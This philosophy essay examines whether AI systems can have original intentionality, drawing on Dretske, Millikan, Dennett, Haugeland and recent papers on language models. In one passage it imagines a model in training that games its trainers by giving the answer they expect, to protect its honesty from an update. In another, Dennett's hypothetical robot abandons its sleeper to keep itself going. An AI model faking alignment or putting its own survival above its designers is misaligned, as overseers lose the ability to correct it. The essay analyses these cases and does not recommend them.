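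Millikan explains a signal's content by what its user does with the signal. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with monkeys' alarm calls. A call means whatever circumstance makes the hearers' response good for their survival. If they respond by climbing a tree, and climbing has helped because it saved monkeys from leopards, the call is about a leopard. A call set off by a shadow is then false. Most such calls could be false, because a needless climb does little harm and missing a leopard may be fatal. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the same point about predator detectors in general.

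Neither theory requires the agent to care what happens to it. A heart has the function of pumping whether or not anyone minds when it stops. Sickness matters in Dretske's account because it changed the connection between the bird's state and its behaviour, and a painless process with the same effect would have mattered in the same way.

An evolved purpose also may not belong to the animal that has something to lose. In *Whose purposes?*, González de Prado Salas argues that such purposes belong to lineages, not individual organisms, and so cannot satisfactorily account for intentionality. Learning does better here because it happens in the same bird that got sick.

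### What an update changes

A toy language model reads "The white object in aisle 4 is a" and can continue only with "charger" or "bin". It has one adjustable number, a weight *w*, and gives "charger" a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*w*). At the start *w* is 1.386, so "charger" has a probability of 80% and "bin" 20%.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Suppose the text continues with "bin". The loss *L* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word, so here it is −ln 0.2, or 1.609. The update rule is:

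*w* ← *w* − η × d*L*/d*w*

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and d*L*/d*w* is how steeply the loss rises as *w* rises. Here the slope equals the probability of "charger", 0.8, so with a learning rate of 0.5, *w* falls by 0.4.

In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right word. The model produces a word and receives a reward *R*, and the update makes that word more or less likely. A simple rule is:

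*w* ← *w* + η × (*R* − *b*) × d ln *p*/d*w*

Here *p* is the probability of the word the model produced, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. Suppose the model produces "charger", somebody who has looked in aisle 4 gives it a reward of −1, and the baseline is 0. The slope of ln *p* is 0.2, so *w* falls by 0.1.

| | *w* | "charger" | "bin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 1.386 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
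| After the prediction update | 0.986 | 72.8% | 27.2% |
| After the reward update | 1.286 | 78.4% | 21.6% |

The model's weight does not change when the model computes its 80% or when the training program computes the loss of 1.609. Only the update changes it. If the same sentence came up again after the prediction update, the loss would be 1.303, so the model has improved by the only measure the procedure contains. It is hard to find anybody who is worse off.

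Changing a reward from negative to positive makes no difference to the model if the baseline shifts by the same amount. Suppose the reward for the word "charger" is −1 and the baseline is 0. If the engineers add 10 to every reward and to the baseline, the word's reward becomes 9, but 9 − 10 is still −1, so the weight falls by the same amount. A reward of −1 sounds like a punishment and a reward of 9 does not, yet the resulting model is the same. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, asks what features a state needs to represent things as good or bad, and a minus sign in the training program does not seem to be one of them.

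The two updates do differ, because the prediction update depended on the text, while the person's reward depended on the object in aisle 4. If the text had said "charger" by mistake, the prediction update would have made "charger" more likely, regardless of what was there.

After releasing a model, engineers usually keep its weights fixed. If the model then labels an object a charger and the user replies that it is a bin, the weights don't change. The reply becomes part of the text the model is processing, so the model may output "bin" for the rest of that conversation, but the next user's conversation starts from the same weights and without the reply.

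Fixed weights are no obstacle for Dretske or Millikan, because on their accounts functions come from a system's history. A deployed model's answer can therefore be wrong even if the error has no effect on the model. Fixing the weights also gives Dretske's account the clear end to learning that Fodor could not find in animals.

### The case for learned content

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies Dretske's ideas to supervised learning and training by reward. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right output, as when the toy model predicted text. Systems trained either way meet Dretske's criteria for agency, since they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But Butlin argues that only systems trained by reward are agents, because only their training is sensitive to the consequences of outputs.

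Suppose a robot reaches a junction. Turning right earns 1 point for dust and leads to a dead end, while turning left earns nothing at first but leads to a charger worth 10 points. Supervised learning would train the robot to take whichever turn the engineers had marked as correct. Reinforcement learning can credit the left turn with the 10 points that came later.

That argument is about agency, but it also bears on content if functions determine content. A state that survives this kind of training because it helped the robot reach chargers gets its function partly from where the chargers were. An engineer set the reward for reaching a charger at 10 points but did not have to label the correct turns.

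Language models are a harder case, because most of their training is prediction of text. Butlin argued in 2021 that this gives their states no function that concerns the world, only functions that concern relations between words, although he has since modified his position. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree. They hold that a model's internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

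- it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain;
- training selected it because it carries that information.

The information condition is the easier one to meet. The training text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it had dealings with the world. Models get this information second-hand, but people often do too, and most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any.

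For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows pretraining, in which people compare a model's answers and engineers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. When people prefer answers partly for their accuracy, internal states persist through this training because they help the model answer accurately, so their function is to track the facts. A model that often makes things up can still have such states, just as a monkey's alarm calls can still be about leopards even if many of them are false.

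More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict sentences more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Other researchers found patterns of activity inside it that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered the pattern for one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that Othello-GPT seems to contain a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. It therefore more plausibly has states about particular squares than a consistent model of the whole game.

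Millière and Buckner also describe how researchers could check whether a particular mistake comes from a misrepresentation. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Researchers can use a probe, a small program that reads information from the model's activity, to see whether the model has encoded the subject as plural. They can then change that encoding to singular without changing anything else. If the model now writes "is", they have some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. They can do this without asking whether the mistake had bad consequences for the model. But the check presupposes that the encoding has the function of tracking the subject's number, and a theory of function has to justify that assumption.

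### What training selected for

Learned functions bring back the disjunction problem, because it is often unclear what training selected a state for. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe an imaginary credit-scoring network called SmartCredit, which gives a loan applicant named Lucie a score of 550. The bank's programmers trained it on millions of old cases to reduce the difference between its output and a human assessor's score. Lucie naturally takes 550 to be about her creditworthiness.

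But the training rewarded agreement with the assessors, whether or not the borrowers repaid. If the assessors had marked down everybody from one part of town, a low score for a reliable borrower who lived there would have counted as a success. So the function of the network's output may be to indicate what an assessor would have said.

The same doubt applies to models that learn from human ratings. Raters can reward an answer only for seeming accurate, so a state that persists through this training could have the function of tracking what is true or of tracking what convinces raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière's partial answer depends on why the raters approved. If a rater looked in aisle 4 and approved of "bin" because there was a bin there, the bin is part of the explanation of why the state persisted. Training favours states about the facts when raters check those facts, but this is much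 less clear when they go by how confident an answer sounds.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to giving this stage of training so much weight. Models that have only been pretrained already produce impressive text, and he thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal later procedure determined whether a model has intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has nothing to do with whether its states are about the world, since many simple animals have states that are about the world. I think they are right.

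Grindrod also imagines training a model on a sophisticated invented language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict that language very well, so good prediction does not show that a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because text carries no information about the world unless the world has shaped it.

### Grindrod's use of Millikan

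Grindrod thinks the words a model produces are a better place to look for meaning than its internal states. On Millikan's theory, a word gets its function from its history of use, much as a heart gets its function from its history of pumping. People keep saying "bin" because it gets hearers to think of bins, which is useful to both speakers and hearers. The word therefore has this function even if a speaker has no particular thought or intention when using it. A statement's function is to give the hearer a true belief, and a false statement fails to do this.

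The word's history has to help explain why it appeared on this occasion. The history doesn't explain this when an ant happens to trace the letters "bin" in the sand or, according to Grindrod, when a simple program chooses each word by how often it follows the one before. A large language model is different because it learned from a vast record of how people have used the word and became sensitive to the factors that led them to use it.

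Even if this is right, it hardly applies to the warehouse robot, whose marker is not a word in any language. It also makes the model's words depend on human speakers. Grindrod accepts this, but points out that everybody who talks about Aristotle today depends on people who knew him. The comparison is fair, and it puts the model in the same position as a child who has just learned the name. But if original intentionality is aboutness that nothing else confers, the name has only derived intentionality when either of them uses it. The child may also have thoughts of its own, and Grindrod does not try to show that the model has any.

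### Two identical files

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a strange consequence of tying content to history. Suppose engineers train one model, then give another random weights that happen, by an extraordinary coincidence, to match the first model's exactly. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states are not about anything, because nothing in its history makes some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Even a brief period of training would begin to change that.

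If somebody mixed up the two files, no test of the models themselves could reveal which was which, because they would give the same answers to every question and be equally useful. Bickhard made the same complaint with his lion formed by chance. A defender can reply that some ordinary properties also depend on how a thing came about. A burn from a lamp may be exactly like a sunburn, but it is not a sunburn, because the sun did not cause it.

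When a company copies a trained model onto a thousand machines, each copy inherits the functions that the training established, because each has its weights as a result of that training.

### Whether a correction is a loss

Someone who thinks aboutness requires stakes can grant that training gives a model functions but deny that it gives the model anything to lose. Tuning, for comparison, corrects a piano without harming it. Tuning replaces the strings' old tension, just as an update replaces a model's old weights, but it is hard to say what either change harms.

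Evolution does involve losses, because animals die. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that selection favours a state because the information it carries helped the system's "persistence and/or reproduction". This fits rabbits better than it fits the toy model, which persisted whatever it output. Training only weakened its tendency to output "charger". Companies retire models that perform badly, but not after one wrong word.

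Training is closer to what happened to the young bird. When the bird ate the poisonous butterfly, it got sick, which was the loss, and the connection between its state and its behaviour changed, which was the correction. An update to a model makes the same kind of correction without a loss like the sickness.

For Dretske, the correction is enough. Someone who thinks stakes are necessary will say that without the sickness, eating the butterfly would not have been a mistake *for the bird*. People often learn from harmless mistakes, as when they use flash cards, but a defender of this view can answer that people still have plenty to lose in general. To test the disagreement, we would need a learner with nothing to lose at all, and whether a language model is one depends on what we take the model to be.

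### What could bear a loss

The most detailed account of what it would take for a machine to undergo consequences comes from a paper about accountability. Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, use the term "consequence reception" for a sanction's producing a lasting change in whatever generates a system's future behaviour. They begin with the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver got a criminal record, while nothing happened to the software that had failed to classify her correctly. They do not offer a theory of aboutness, but their conditions are useful for finding out who or what could bear a loss:

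- there is a boundary around the thing that the consequence is supposed to affect;
- the effects of consequences accumulate somewhere that persists;
- they turn into lasting changes of structure;
- the system's later behaviour depends on those changes.

Hu and Rong argue that an update to a model's weights meets the last condition but does not by itself amount to reception, because later updates can overwrite it and an earlier copy of the model is unaffected by it. They conclude that current agents built on language models meet none of the conditions. Telling a deployed model that it has been punished only adds words to the text it is processing, and the punishment lasts only as long as those words remain in the text.

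Suppose a company has a purchasing agent built on a language model. The agent has a budget of $1,000 and keeps a file of notes, one of which incorrectly lists a supplier as delivering on Sundays. Because of this error, the agent spends $200 on an order that arrives too late to be useful.

The mistake doesn't change the model's weights, which may be serving thousands of other users at the time. The run of the program that placed the order ends when its task is finished, and would have ended then even if the note had been true. The company has clearly lost $200, just as the warehouse owner had to pay for a technician.

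If anything in the machine has lost something, the best candidate is the agent that persists from one task to the next, with its notes and its money. It can now place only $800 worth of orders. But it is unclear what counts as part of this agent. The company could replace the language model with a newer one and keep the notes and the budget, or keep the model and delete the notes, and it is hard to say in which case the agent would survive. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar question about whether content belongs to the underlying model, a planning component, or the whole arrangement of model and tools.

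Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, suggests a condition that could help. An agent needs some unity of purpose, so that it weighs its goals against one another in a fairly stable way and does not undo with one action what it achieved with another. If the purchasing agent saved money on Monday in order to buy a machine on Friday, the wasted $200 would set back that plan. If its orders were unrelated, the loss would set back little. A separate problem is that the company gave the agent its budget and its purposes.

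### Copies, pauses and backups

Copying makes it harder to tie aboutness to loss. Suppose the company had copied the whole agent the day before and given the copy its own $1,000. The copy has the same note, which is just as false, but nobody asks it to order anything, so it loses nothing. Someone who thinks aboutness depends on stakes has to say that the copy's note is about Sunday deliveries because the copy *would* lose something if it acted on the note.

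If the company switches the agent off for a year, nothing in it decays, whereas a cell without food would die. The agent's circumstances may get worse in the meantime, for instance if prices rise, but it does not have to do anything to stay in existence. This counts against treating it as a self-maintaining system, though it may still have something to lose when it is running.

Restoring the agent from a backup brings back its false note but not the $200, because the money was never in the backup. If the supplier also refunds the money, both the loss and what the agent learned from it are gone, and the agent may well place the same order next week. An animal cannot be restored in this way to its state before a mistake. But if the company deleted every copy of the agent, including the backups, the agent would be gone for good.

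Geoffrey Hinton has proposed "mortal computation", which ties a program to one piece of hardware so that nobody could easily copy it elsewhere. Destroying the machine would then be much more like a death, but Hu and Rong point out that being hard to replace is not the same as being changed by consequences.

Hu and Rong's own evidence gives good reason to doubt that aboutness requires consequence reception. They describe patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain who took part in a card-game experiment. The patients could explain the rules and predict which choices would harm them, but made those choices anyway. Hu and Rong conclude that the patients' understanding is intact and that only reception is missing. But if the patients understand the game, their thoughts are about the game even without reception.

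One could reply that these patients learned from consequences for many years before the damage, and that their thoughts still get their content from that time. This is plausible, but it implies that past reception is enough. A deployed model with fixed weights would then be in a similar position, if its training counted as reception.

### A model that reasons about its own training

In the toy example, nothing in the model could be worse off after an update. This account may be too simple for a model that can reason about training. Suppose a model in training concludes that one answer is right but that its trainers expect another. It gives the expected answer because it reasons that the answer it thinks right would get a low reward, and that the resulting update would make it less honest.

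Whether a correction can be a loss for a model may depend on whether the model has goals. Tuning a piano sets back no goals, because a piano has none. If a model does have a goal, an update that weakens the goal is a setback by the standard of that goal, even if the model then scores better. Similarly, a person who valued honesty would have a reason to avoid a course that made people more successful by turning them into liars. And if a model changes its answer because of what training would otherwise do to it, the prospect of an update affects its behaviour before any update takes place.

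But the reasoning would not show that the model had something to lose. People have written a great deal about how training might change an AI's goals, and a model trained on this writing might produce similar reasoning without having a goal to protect. The reasoning also might not have led to the answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content of a model's written reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct.

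Better evidence would not remove another difficulty. The thought "Training will take away my honesty" seems to be about training. But if a model's states can be about the world only when the model has something to lose, taking this thought at face value as evidence that it has something to lose is circular. Dretske and Millikan avoid this circle, since on their accounts the thought could get its content from the model's earlier training. However, the thought would then be about training whether or not the model had anything to protect.

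## Whether stakes given by a designer can ground original intentionality

A machine may have something to lose only because somebody gave it that thing for a purpose. The purchasing agent had $1,000 because a company wanted supplies, and the warehouse robot needs to recharge because its engineers chose to run it on a battery. One could object that if a machine's stakes come from its makers, any intentionality those stakes support is derived rather than original, however much the machine stands to lose.

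The objection relies on a contrast with human beings, whose stakes nobody gave them. Dennett thinks there is no such contrast.

### A coin tester's first day in Panama

Dennett imagines a coin tester that is moved to Panama after ten years of service in the United States. On its first day there, a customer inserts a Panamanian coin, and the tester goes into the state it used to enter for quarters. Dennett asks whether it has correctly detected the Panamanian coin or mistaken it for a quarter.

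Dennett's answer depends on how the machine got there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it accepts the Panamanian coin, then its function is already to detect that coin, and accepting one is not a mistake. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance of the coin means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody sees that the machine is useful.

Most philosophers would accept this about a coin tester but not about a person. Suppose somebody takes a man called Jones, without his knowledge, to a distant planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. Jones looks out of a window and sees one. Believers in original intentionality think there is a fact about whether he now has a false belief about a horse or a true belief about the other animal. Dennett applies the same rules to Jones as to the coin tester. He holds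 that what a state means depends on what it is for, and that where the evidence supports two answers equally well, neither is the real one.

Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees that minds owe their purposes to natural selection but thinks those purposes are mostly definite, because what selection favoured is a matter of historical fact even where we lack evidence of it.

### The robot and the sleeper

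Dennett's second example is a person who wants to see the 25th century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than four hundred years. A fixed installation could not move out of the way if someone decided to build a freeway through it, so the person designs a giant robot to carry the capsule.

Nobody will be awake to steer the robot, so it will have to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel and work out when to cooperate with them. It will set itself secondary goals, some of which may take a century and some of which may be bad for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission for a different one.

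According to the objection about borrowed stakes, this robot's states are about fuel and danger only because the sleeper wanted protection. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes all living things as survival machines for their genes. If the sleeper's purpose makes the robot's intentionality derived, then ours seems to derive from our genes, and Dennett says that they, not we, are the "Unmeant Meaners". He later applies the term to natural selection instead, since genes benefit from the process but design nothing.

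His argument presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks that original intentionality requires stakes:

1. The robot got its stakes from an outside source that built it to serve an end other than the robot's own.
2. Human beings got their stakes in the same way, from natural selection.
3. Stakes that come from such a source either can ground original intentionality or cannot.
4. If they can, being designed does not disqualify the robot.
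5. If they cannot, human beings have no original intentionality either.

Dennett accepts that human beings have no original intentionality. He thinks our thoughts really are about things, but in the same derived way as a shopping list. Anyone who finds this unbelievable has to allow that a designed robot might have original intentionality, though it could still lack it for another reason, such as having the wrong kind of stakes.

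The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Dennett says that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. If derived intentionality has to come from something that already has intentionality, natural selection seems unable to confer it, so human intentionality counts as original by definition. Dennett replies that selection still favours things for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood. He thinks selection's intentionality is as real as ours.

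Escaping by definition is also awkward because it makes the crucial difference between a person and the robot the fact that the robot's maker could think. Suppose a laboratory designed an embryo gene by gene to produce a devoted nurse for a sleeping millionaire. When the child was hungry and looked for bread, few people would say that the child's thoughts were about bread only because the laboratory had intended them to be. A thinking maker with a purpose is therefore not enough to make somebody's thoughts derived.

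### Whether selection is like a designer

Bickhard thinks Dennett confuses two different relationships. People give a text or a chess machine its meaning by interpreting it, and Bickhard says evolution does nothing like that for animals.

The difference appears when the source changes its mind. The franchise holder in Panama can make the American quarter count as a slug without altering the coin tester. The warehouse robot's engineers could change their minds every hour about what the robot was for, and it would still stop when its battery was empty. They caused it to need current, but the need does not depend on their thinking of it as one. Bickhard's point therefore answers the dilemma for any machine that has a real need, as well as for human beings. It does not answer it for a chess machine, because winning is a success for that machine only if people treat it as one.

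Another objection comes from biology. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, says that a computer's intentionality is derived because the programmer's work is enough to explain what the computer is for. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed corkscrews of that type to open them. For selection to work in the same way, the fact that it favoured our ancestors' hearts for pumping blood would have to be enough to give a heart today the function of pumping blood. But this assumes that today's heart is the same type of thing as theirs, and Nanay considers three ways to say what makes it so:

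- Shape fails, because a malformed heart is still a heart.
- Descent fails, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is not a foreleg.
- Shared function makes the explanation circular, because function was the thing to explain.

Nanay also points to a dispute about whether selection explains an individual's traits. Suppose an animal inherits sharp teeth from its mother, who had them because of a mutation, while its blunt-toothed uncle starves. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that mutation and inheritance explain the animal's teeth, and that the uncle's death does not. Others reply that selection helps explain such traits when its effects accumulate over generations.

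If Nanay is right, human intentionality is not derived in the way a programmed computer's is. But by the same standard, the intentionality of machines that learn may not be derived in that way either. Engineers who train a network often do not decide what its internal states will respond to, so their work may not be enough to explain what those states are for. This is consistent with Nanay's conclusion, which is only that Dennett's comparison fails. Nanay does not conclude that computers cannot think or that their intentionality differs from ours.

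Dretske similarly allowed, in a letter that Dennett quotes, that an artifact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when first created. The sleeper's robot might acquire it by learning during its first days or years of service. Dennett answered that if trial and error within one lifetime can give a state its meaning, trial and error over the history of a species should be able to do the same for inherited states.

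Dennett counted Haugeland among his allies in 1988, but Haugeland's later view makes the dispute about origins unimportant. If a bird's evolved function cannot make its state mean "poisonous" rather than "yellow", a robot's designed function cannot settle what its states mean either. On this view, if the robot lacks original intentionality, that is because it is not committed to any standards, not because somebody designed it.

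### Acting for someone else's ends

The objection also assumes that a machine with borrowed purposes can have only borrowed thoughts. Don Berkich distinguishes original intentionality from original agency, the capacity to act on purposes that do not come from someone else. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* argues that machines cannot have original agency.

Ted rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires when anyone opens his door. If it kills the postman, Ted is to blame. He then builds a robot that scans faces and shoots anybody who is not in its database of friends. The robot adds people to the database when it sees Ted open the door and talk to them in a normal tone. This saves the postman, but one day he is ill and the robot shoots his substitute. Although the robot has not malfunctioned, it should be scrapped, and Ted should still be confined to a secure hospital.

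The argument generalises from this case to all machines. Agents need original agency, but anything people design and program has only derived agency. Since people have to design and program every machine, no machine can be an agent. Training by reward makes no difference, because the agency then derives from whoever gives the rewards. If a machine surprises its designer, the designer deserves more credit, but the machine's agency is still derived.

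Even if this is right about agency, it does not show that the robot's states are about people only in a derived way. Suppose Ted had hired a gullible guard and told him to shoot strangers. Ted would be largely to blame for the shooting, but the guard's belief that a stranger was at the door would still be the guard's own. The robot may have misrepresented the substitute as an enemy without being responsible for it, which Toribio would call mindless misrepresentation.

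*Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) also gives reasons to doubt the claim about design. It responds to Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued that computers cannot act because acting requires intentions, and intentions require a first-person perspective that no amount of third-person information could produce. Berkich thinks Baker's idea of a program is too narrow. It fits a toy car that follows a route cut into a notched disk, but many machines are more like a car that detects obstacles and cuts new notches in its own disk.

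The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity are a real example. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the ground and planned their own routes around rocks and slopes, which Berkich calls the crudest sort of intention-formation. If a map showed a clear path where there was a boulder, it was wrong because of the boulder, not because of anything mission control decided. It remains open what made the map represent boulders in the first place, and the same question arises for the warehouse robot's marker.

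### Caring built from simpler caring

Another view would exclude most present machines because of how they are organised, not because they have makers. In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett recalls that he used to explain the mind by replacing the imaginary little man in the head with a committee of simpler parts. Repeatedly dividing these parts was supposed to yield parts so dumb that a purely mechanical explanation would do. He later came to think that real minds need parts that themselves have simple forms of agency and caring. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) point out that this is in tension with his earlier view.

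*Desire homuncularism* holds that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. Its account of the simplest kind of purpose comes from Terrence Deacon. Two processes that would each run down alone can interfere with each other in a way that makes both last longer. Nature can build more elaborate purposes from such beginnings.

One argument for the view compares a company with a volunteer club. A company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee. But if three birdwatchers replace three hill walkers in a club of ten, the club's goals change, because they are made up of what its members want. On this view, a real mind is like the club, because its goals are made up of the goals of its parts.

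The other argument is that it is harder to fake the satisfaction of such goals. Somebody could satisfy a company's profit motive by altering a spreadsheet, but to fool the club they would have to fool each member separately. Having many such goals is supposed to tie the whole more firmly to the world. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has a complex model of the game, but its goal is as simple as a thermostat's. Modern language models may likewise be what the philosopher Keith Frankish calls "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but want nothing.

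Neither argument shows that the parts have to care. Suppose twenty thermostats control a building's heating by averaging their individual settings. Replacing one changes the building's target temperature, and fooling the system requires fooling most of them. Yet nobody would say that the building cares how warm it is. A defender would reply that living cells work to maintain themselves and thermostats don't. That is a reasonable reply, but it explains caring by self-maintenance, so the comparison with clubs adds little. *Desire homuncularism* also allows that something non-living could be organised in the right way, so an engineer could presumably build it.

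### When stakes become the agent's own

Asking who supplied an agent's stakes has not separated people from machines. It may be better to ask how the stakes work now. Three conditions seem relevant:

- the stake remains when the designer's purpose lapses;
- what the agent stands to gain can conflict with what the designer wanted;
- the agent's organisation depends on the stake, so that nobody could remove it and leave the rest much as it was.

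Human beings meet all of these conditions, even if we treat natural selection as a designer whose purpose is to spread genes. People who are too old to have children still need to eat. People who use contraception pursue what they want instead of spreading their genes. The need for food affects nearly everything about a human body, from how it grows to when it sleeps.

The first condition rules out the coin tester, since no coin is the wrong one once nobody uses the machine. But the condition is too weak, because an abandoned lawnmower still needs petrol and so would meet it. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, suggests a way to strengthen it. Swampman is a person's double that, like Bickhard's lion, forms by chance. Lalor thinks its states can come to have content, provided that something explains why the structures behind them continue to exist and also gives those structures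 a function. How a structure began then matters less. A panda's thumb began as a wrist bone but is now there because it works as a thumb. A routine that an engineer wrote for one purpose might likewise persist because of what it now does for the machine. The abandoned lawnmower would not meet this stronger condition, since its engine is still there only because steel lasts.

Conflict with the designer's aims is not enough either. A car whose brakes stick is not doing what its manufacturer wanted, but it has not acquired interests of its own. According to *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, many philosophers who think that getting what one desires makes one's life go better count only genuine desires, to exclude certain compulsions. A machine's unwanted habit could be more like a compulsion than a stake. The condition about organisation helps rule out the sticking brakes, because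 a mechanic can free them without changing anything else about the car.

Suppose the warehouse's owner goes bankrupt and nobody switches off the sweeping robot. It keeps driving to its chargers for as long as the building has power, so its need outlasts the owner's purpose, but the same is true of the lawnmower. The robot's need and the owner's purpose could also have conflicted before the bankruptcy. The owner might have wanted the last aisle swept before an inspection, even if the robot's battery ran out, while its program sent it to charge at 10%.

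But an engineer could end that conflict by changing one number. They could also power the robot through a cable and delete the charging routine, and it would sweep and map the floor as before. A fox that a vet feeds through a tube no longer has to hunt, but its cells still repair and rebuild its body. The robot doesn't repair or rebuild itself, so it fails the third condition, and its stake in staying charged is at best partly its own.

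The sleeper's robot could meet all three conditions, even though a designer gave it everything it started with. Suppose cooling the capsule takes a third of the robot's power, and fuel becomes scarce in 2250. By then the robot has rebuilt most of its body and learned which other robots will trade fuel for repairs. It leaves the capsule in a cave and carries on without it. The sleeper's purpose no longer guides what the robot does, and the robot's survival now conflicts with that purpose. Its repairs, alliances and plans all depend on its stake in keeping itself going, so removing that stake would leave little of its organisation intact.

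If another robot had instead persuaded it to carry a different sleeper, it would have defied its designer just as much. But it would only have changed whom it served, and the rest of its organisation could have stayed the same.

Even stakes that are fully the robot's own would settle only some of what its states are about. Suppose the robot never abandons the capsule, but a slow leak kills the sleeper in 2150 without setting off an alarm. The robot spends the next 251 years in a state that its designer would have read as "sleeper safe". By the designer's standard, that state is false once the sleeper dies. But the robot still finds fuel and repairs itself as well as before, so its survival gives no reason to say that the state was ever about the sleeper and not just about the capsule's instruments. Dennett would probably say that there is no further fact to find. Anyone who thinks the robot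 is wrong about the sleeper, independently of the designer's standard, has to find something in the robot other than its need to survive that makes the state false when the sleeper dies.

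## Whether a machine could hold itself to a standard

The sleeper's robot carried a dead sleeper for 251 years, and its need to survive did not make its "sleeper safe" state false, but a standard might have. If the robot had held itself to the standard that a living sleeper uses up oxygen, and had detected that the level in the tank was no longer falling, "sleeper safe" would have conflicted with that finding by the robot's own standard. Haugeland also requires that the agent be able to give up the standard, which makes his the strictest of the requirements for original intentionality. He was confident that no computer could meet it.

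### The highest-priority program

Haugeland's main reason was that a computer, unlike a person, cannot refuse to run its highest-priority program. Haugeland and Pagondiotis come to this by asking what it is to follow a rule. The moon follows one in the sense that it keeps to its orbit at a certain speed, but every physical object follows rules like that. A computer is more interesting because it will behave in accordance with any of countless rules that someone writes for it in a suitable code. A secure operating system can stop another program from running, but Haugeland does not count this as refusing, since the machine is still running its highest-priority program.

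The argument seems to go like this:

1. Everything a computer does, it does by executing its highest-priority program.
2. It cannot refuse to execute that program.
3. An agent can take responsibility for a standard only if it can refuse the rules it is given.
4. So no computer can take responsibility for a standard.

An agent's program may be different from the rules it is given. When a language model runs, the processor carries out a long series of multiplications and additions. A user's instruction, such as "List every white object as a charger", is part of the text those calculations work on. The model may decline the instruction even while the processor performs every multiplication, just as people can refuse although their neurons cannot.

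A defender of the argument could say that somebody wrote the computer's program, whereas a brain has none. The argument then becomes an objection about where the rules came from, and origins did not separate people from machines very well. Suppose a computer simulates the brain of a conscientious objector, neuron by neuron, and the simulation refuses an order. One may doubt that this is a real refusal, but not on the grounds that the processor had to run the simulation, because the chemistry of the original brain was no more optional.

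Haugeland may still be right that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is not just applying a higher-priority rule. Such people often have no rule that covers the case, and may find out what they stand for only by refusing. If so, a machine would need to be able to change its standards without simply looking up when to do so.

### Standards learned from statistics

One reply to Haugeland is that ordinary brain mechanisms make commitment to standards possible. On this view, the standards that determine which objects a creature can represent reflect the statistics of the environment in which its senses evolved and developed. For example, in nearly every scene animals encounter, neighbouring patches that move together belong to the same object. A visual system shaped by such scenes groups those patches, and so treats objects as things that hold together when they move.

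A system can also use statistics to decide when to stop relying on a standard. The warehouse robot had a rule that no current means no charger, so in a power failure it would have deleted every marker on its map. Suppose it had instead learned that one marker in 20 is wrong, independently of the others, and that the power fails on one night in 1,000. It then drives from marker to marker and gets no current at any of them.

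| Markers tried without getting current | Chance that all of them are wrong | Chance of a power failure | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | Wrong marker, by about 50 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,000 | Wrong markers, by about 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Power failure, by about 8 to 1 |

The robot at first attributes the failure to its markers, then doubts the rule after the third failure. This is close to the persistence Haugeland wanted, combined with a willingness to stop. No engineer had to write a special test for power failures.

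The obvious objection is that this changes the meaning of "commitment". If an engineer changed the second figure to one night in 10, the robot would give up the rule at the first marker, without reluctance. The bird that avoids yellow butterflies is also a problem for the reply, since its senses reflect the statistics of the place where its species evolved, and Haugeland denied that the bird could be mistaken about poison.

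The reply tries to meet the charge by distinguishing ordinary representation from a self-conscious kind, in which a creature knows that it is representing something and can examine how. People can ask themselves, for example, whether chargers really do always supply current. The brain's statistical mechanisms are supposed to enable this further ability. That is plausible, and Haugeland never denied that people need brains to be committed to anything. But describing what enables an ability does not fully explain the ability. Lungs enable people to sing, yet a complete account of lungs would not explain what it is to sing in tune.

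The reply works better with the weaker idea of commitment that Jackman's objections to Haugeland suggested. In this weaker sense, how committed someone is to a general belief depends on how much evidence they require before giving it up. The robot described in the table is already committed in this sense, though only slightly.

### A machine that writes its own rules

The robot can doubt its rule about current, but it didn't choose the rule. Kant thought that a rational agent must itself make the laws that bind it. Richard Evans has restated Kant's theory in a computational formalism. A related proposal uses Kant's self-legislating agent as the specification for a machine that reprograms itself.

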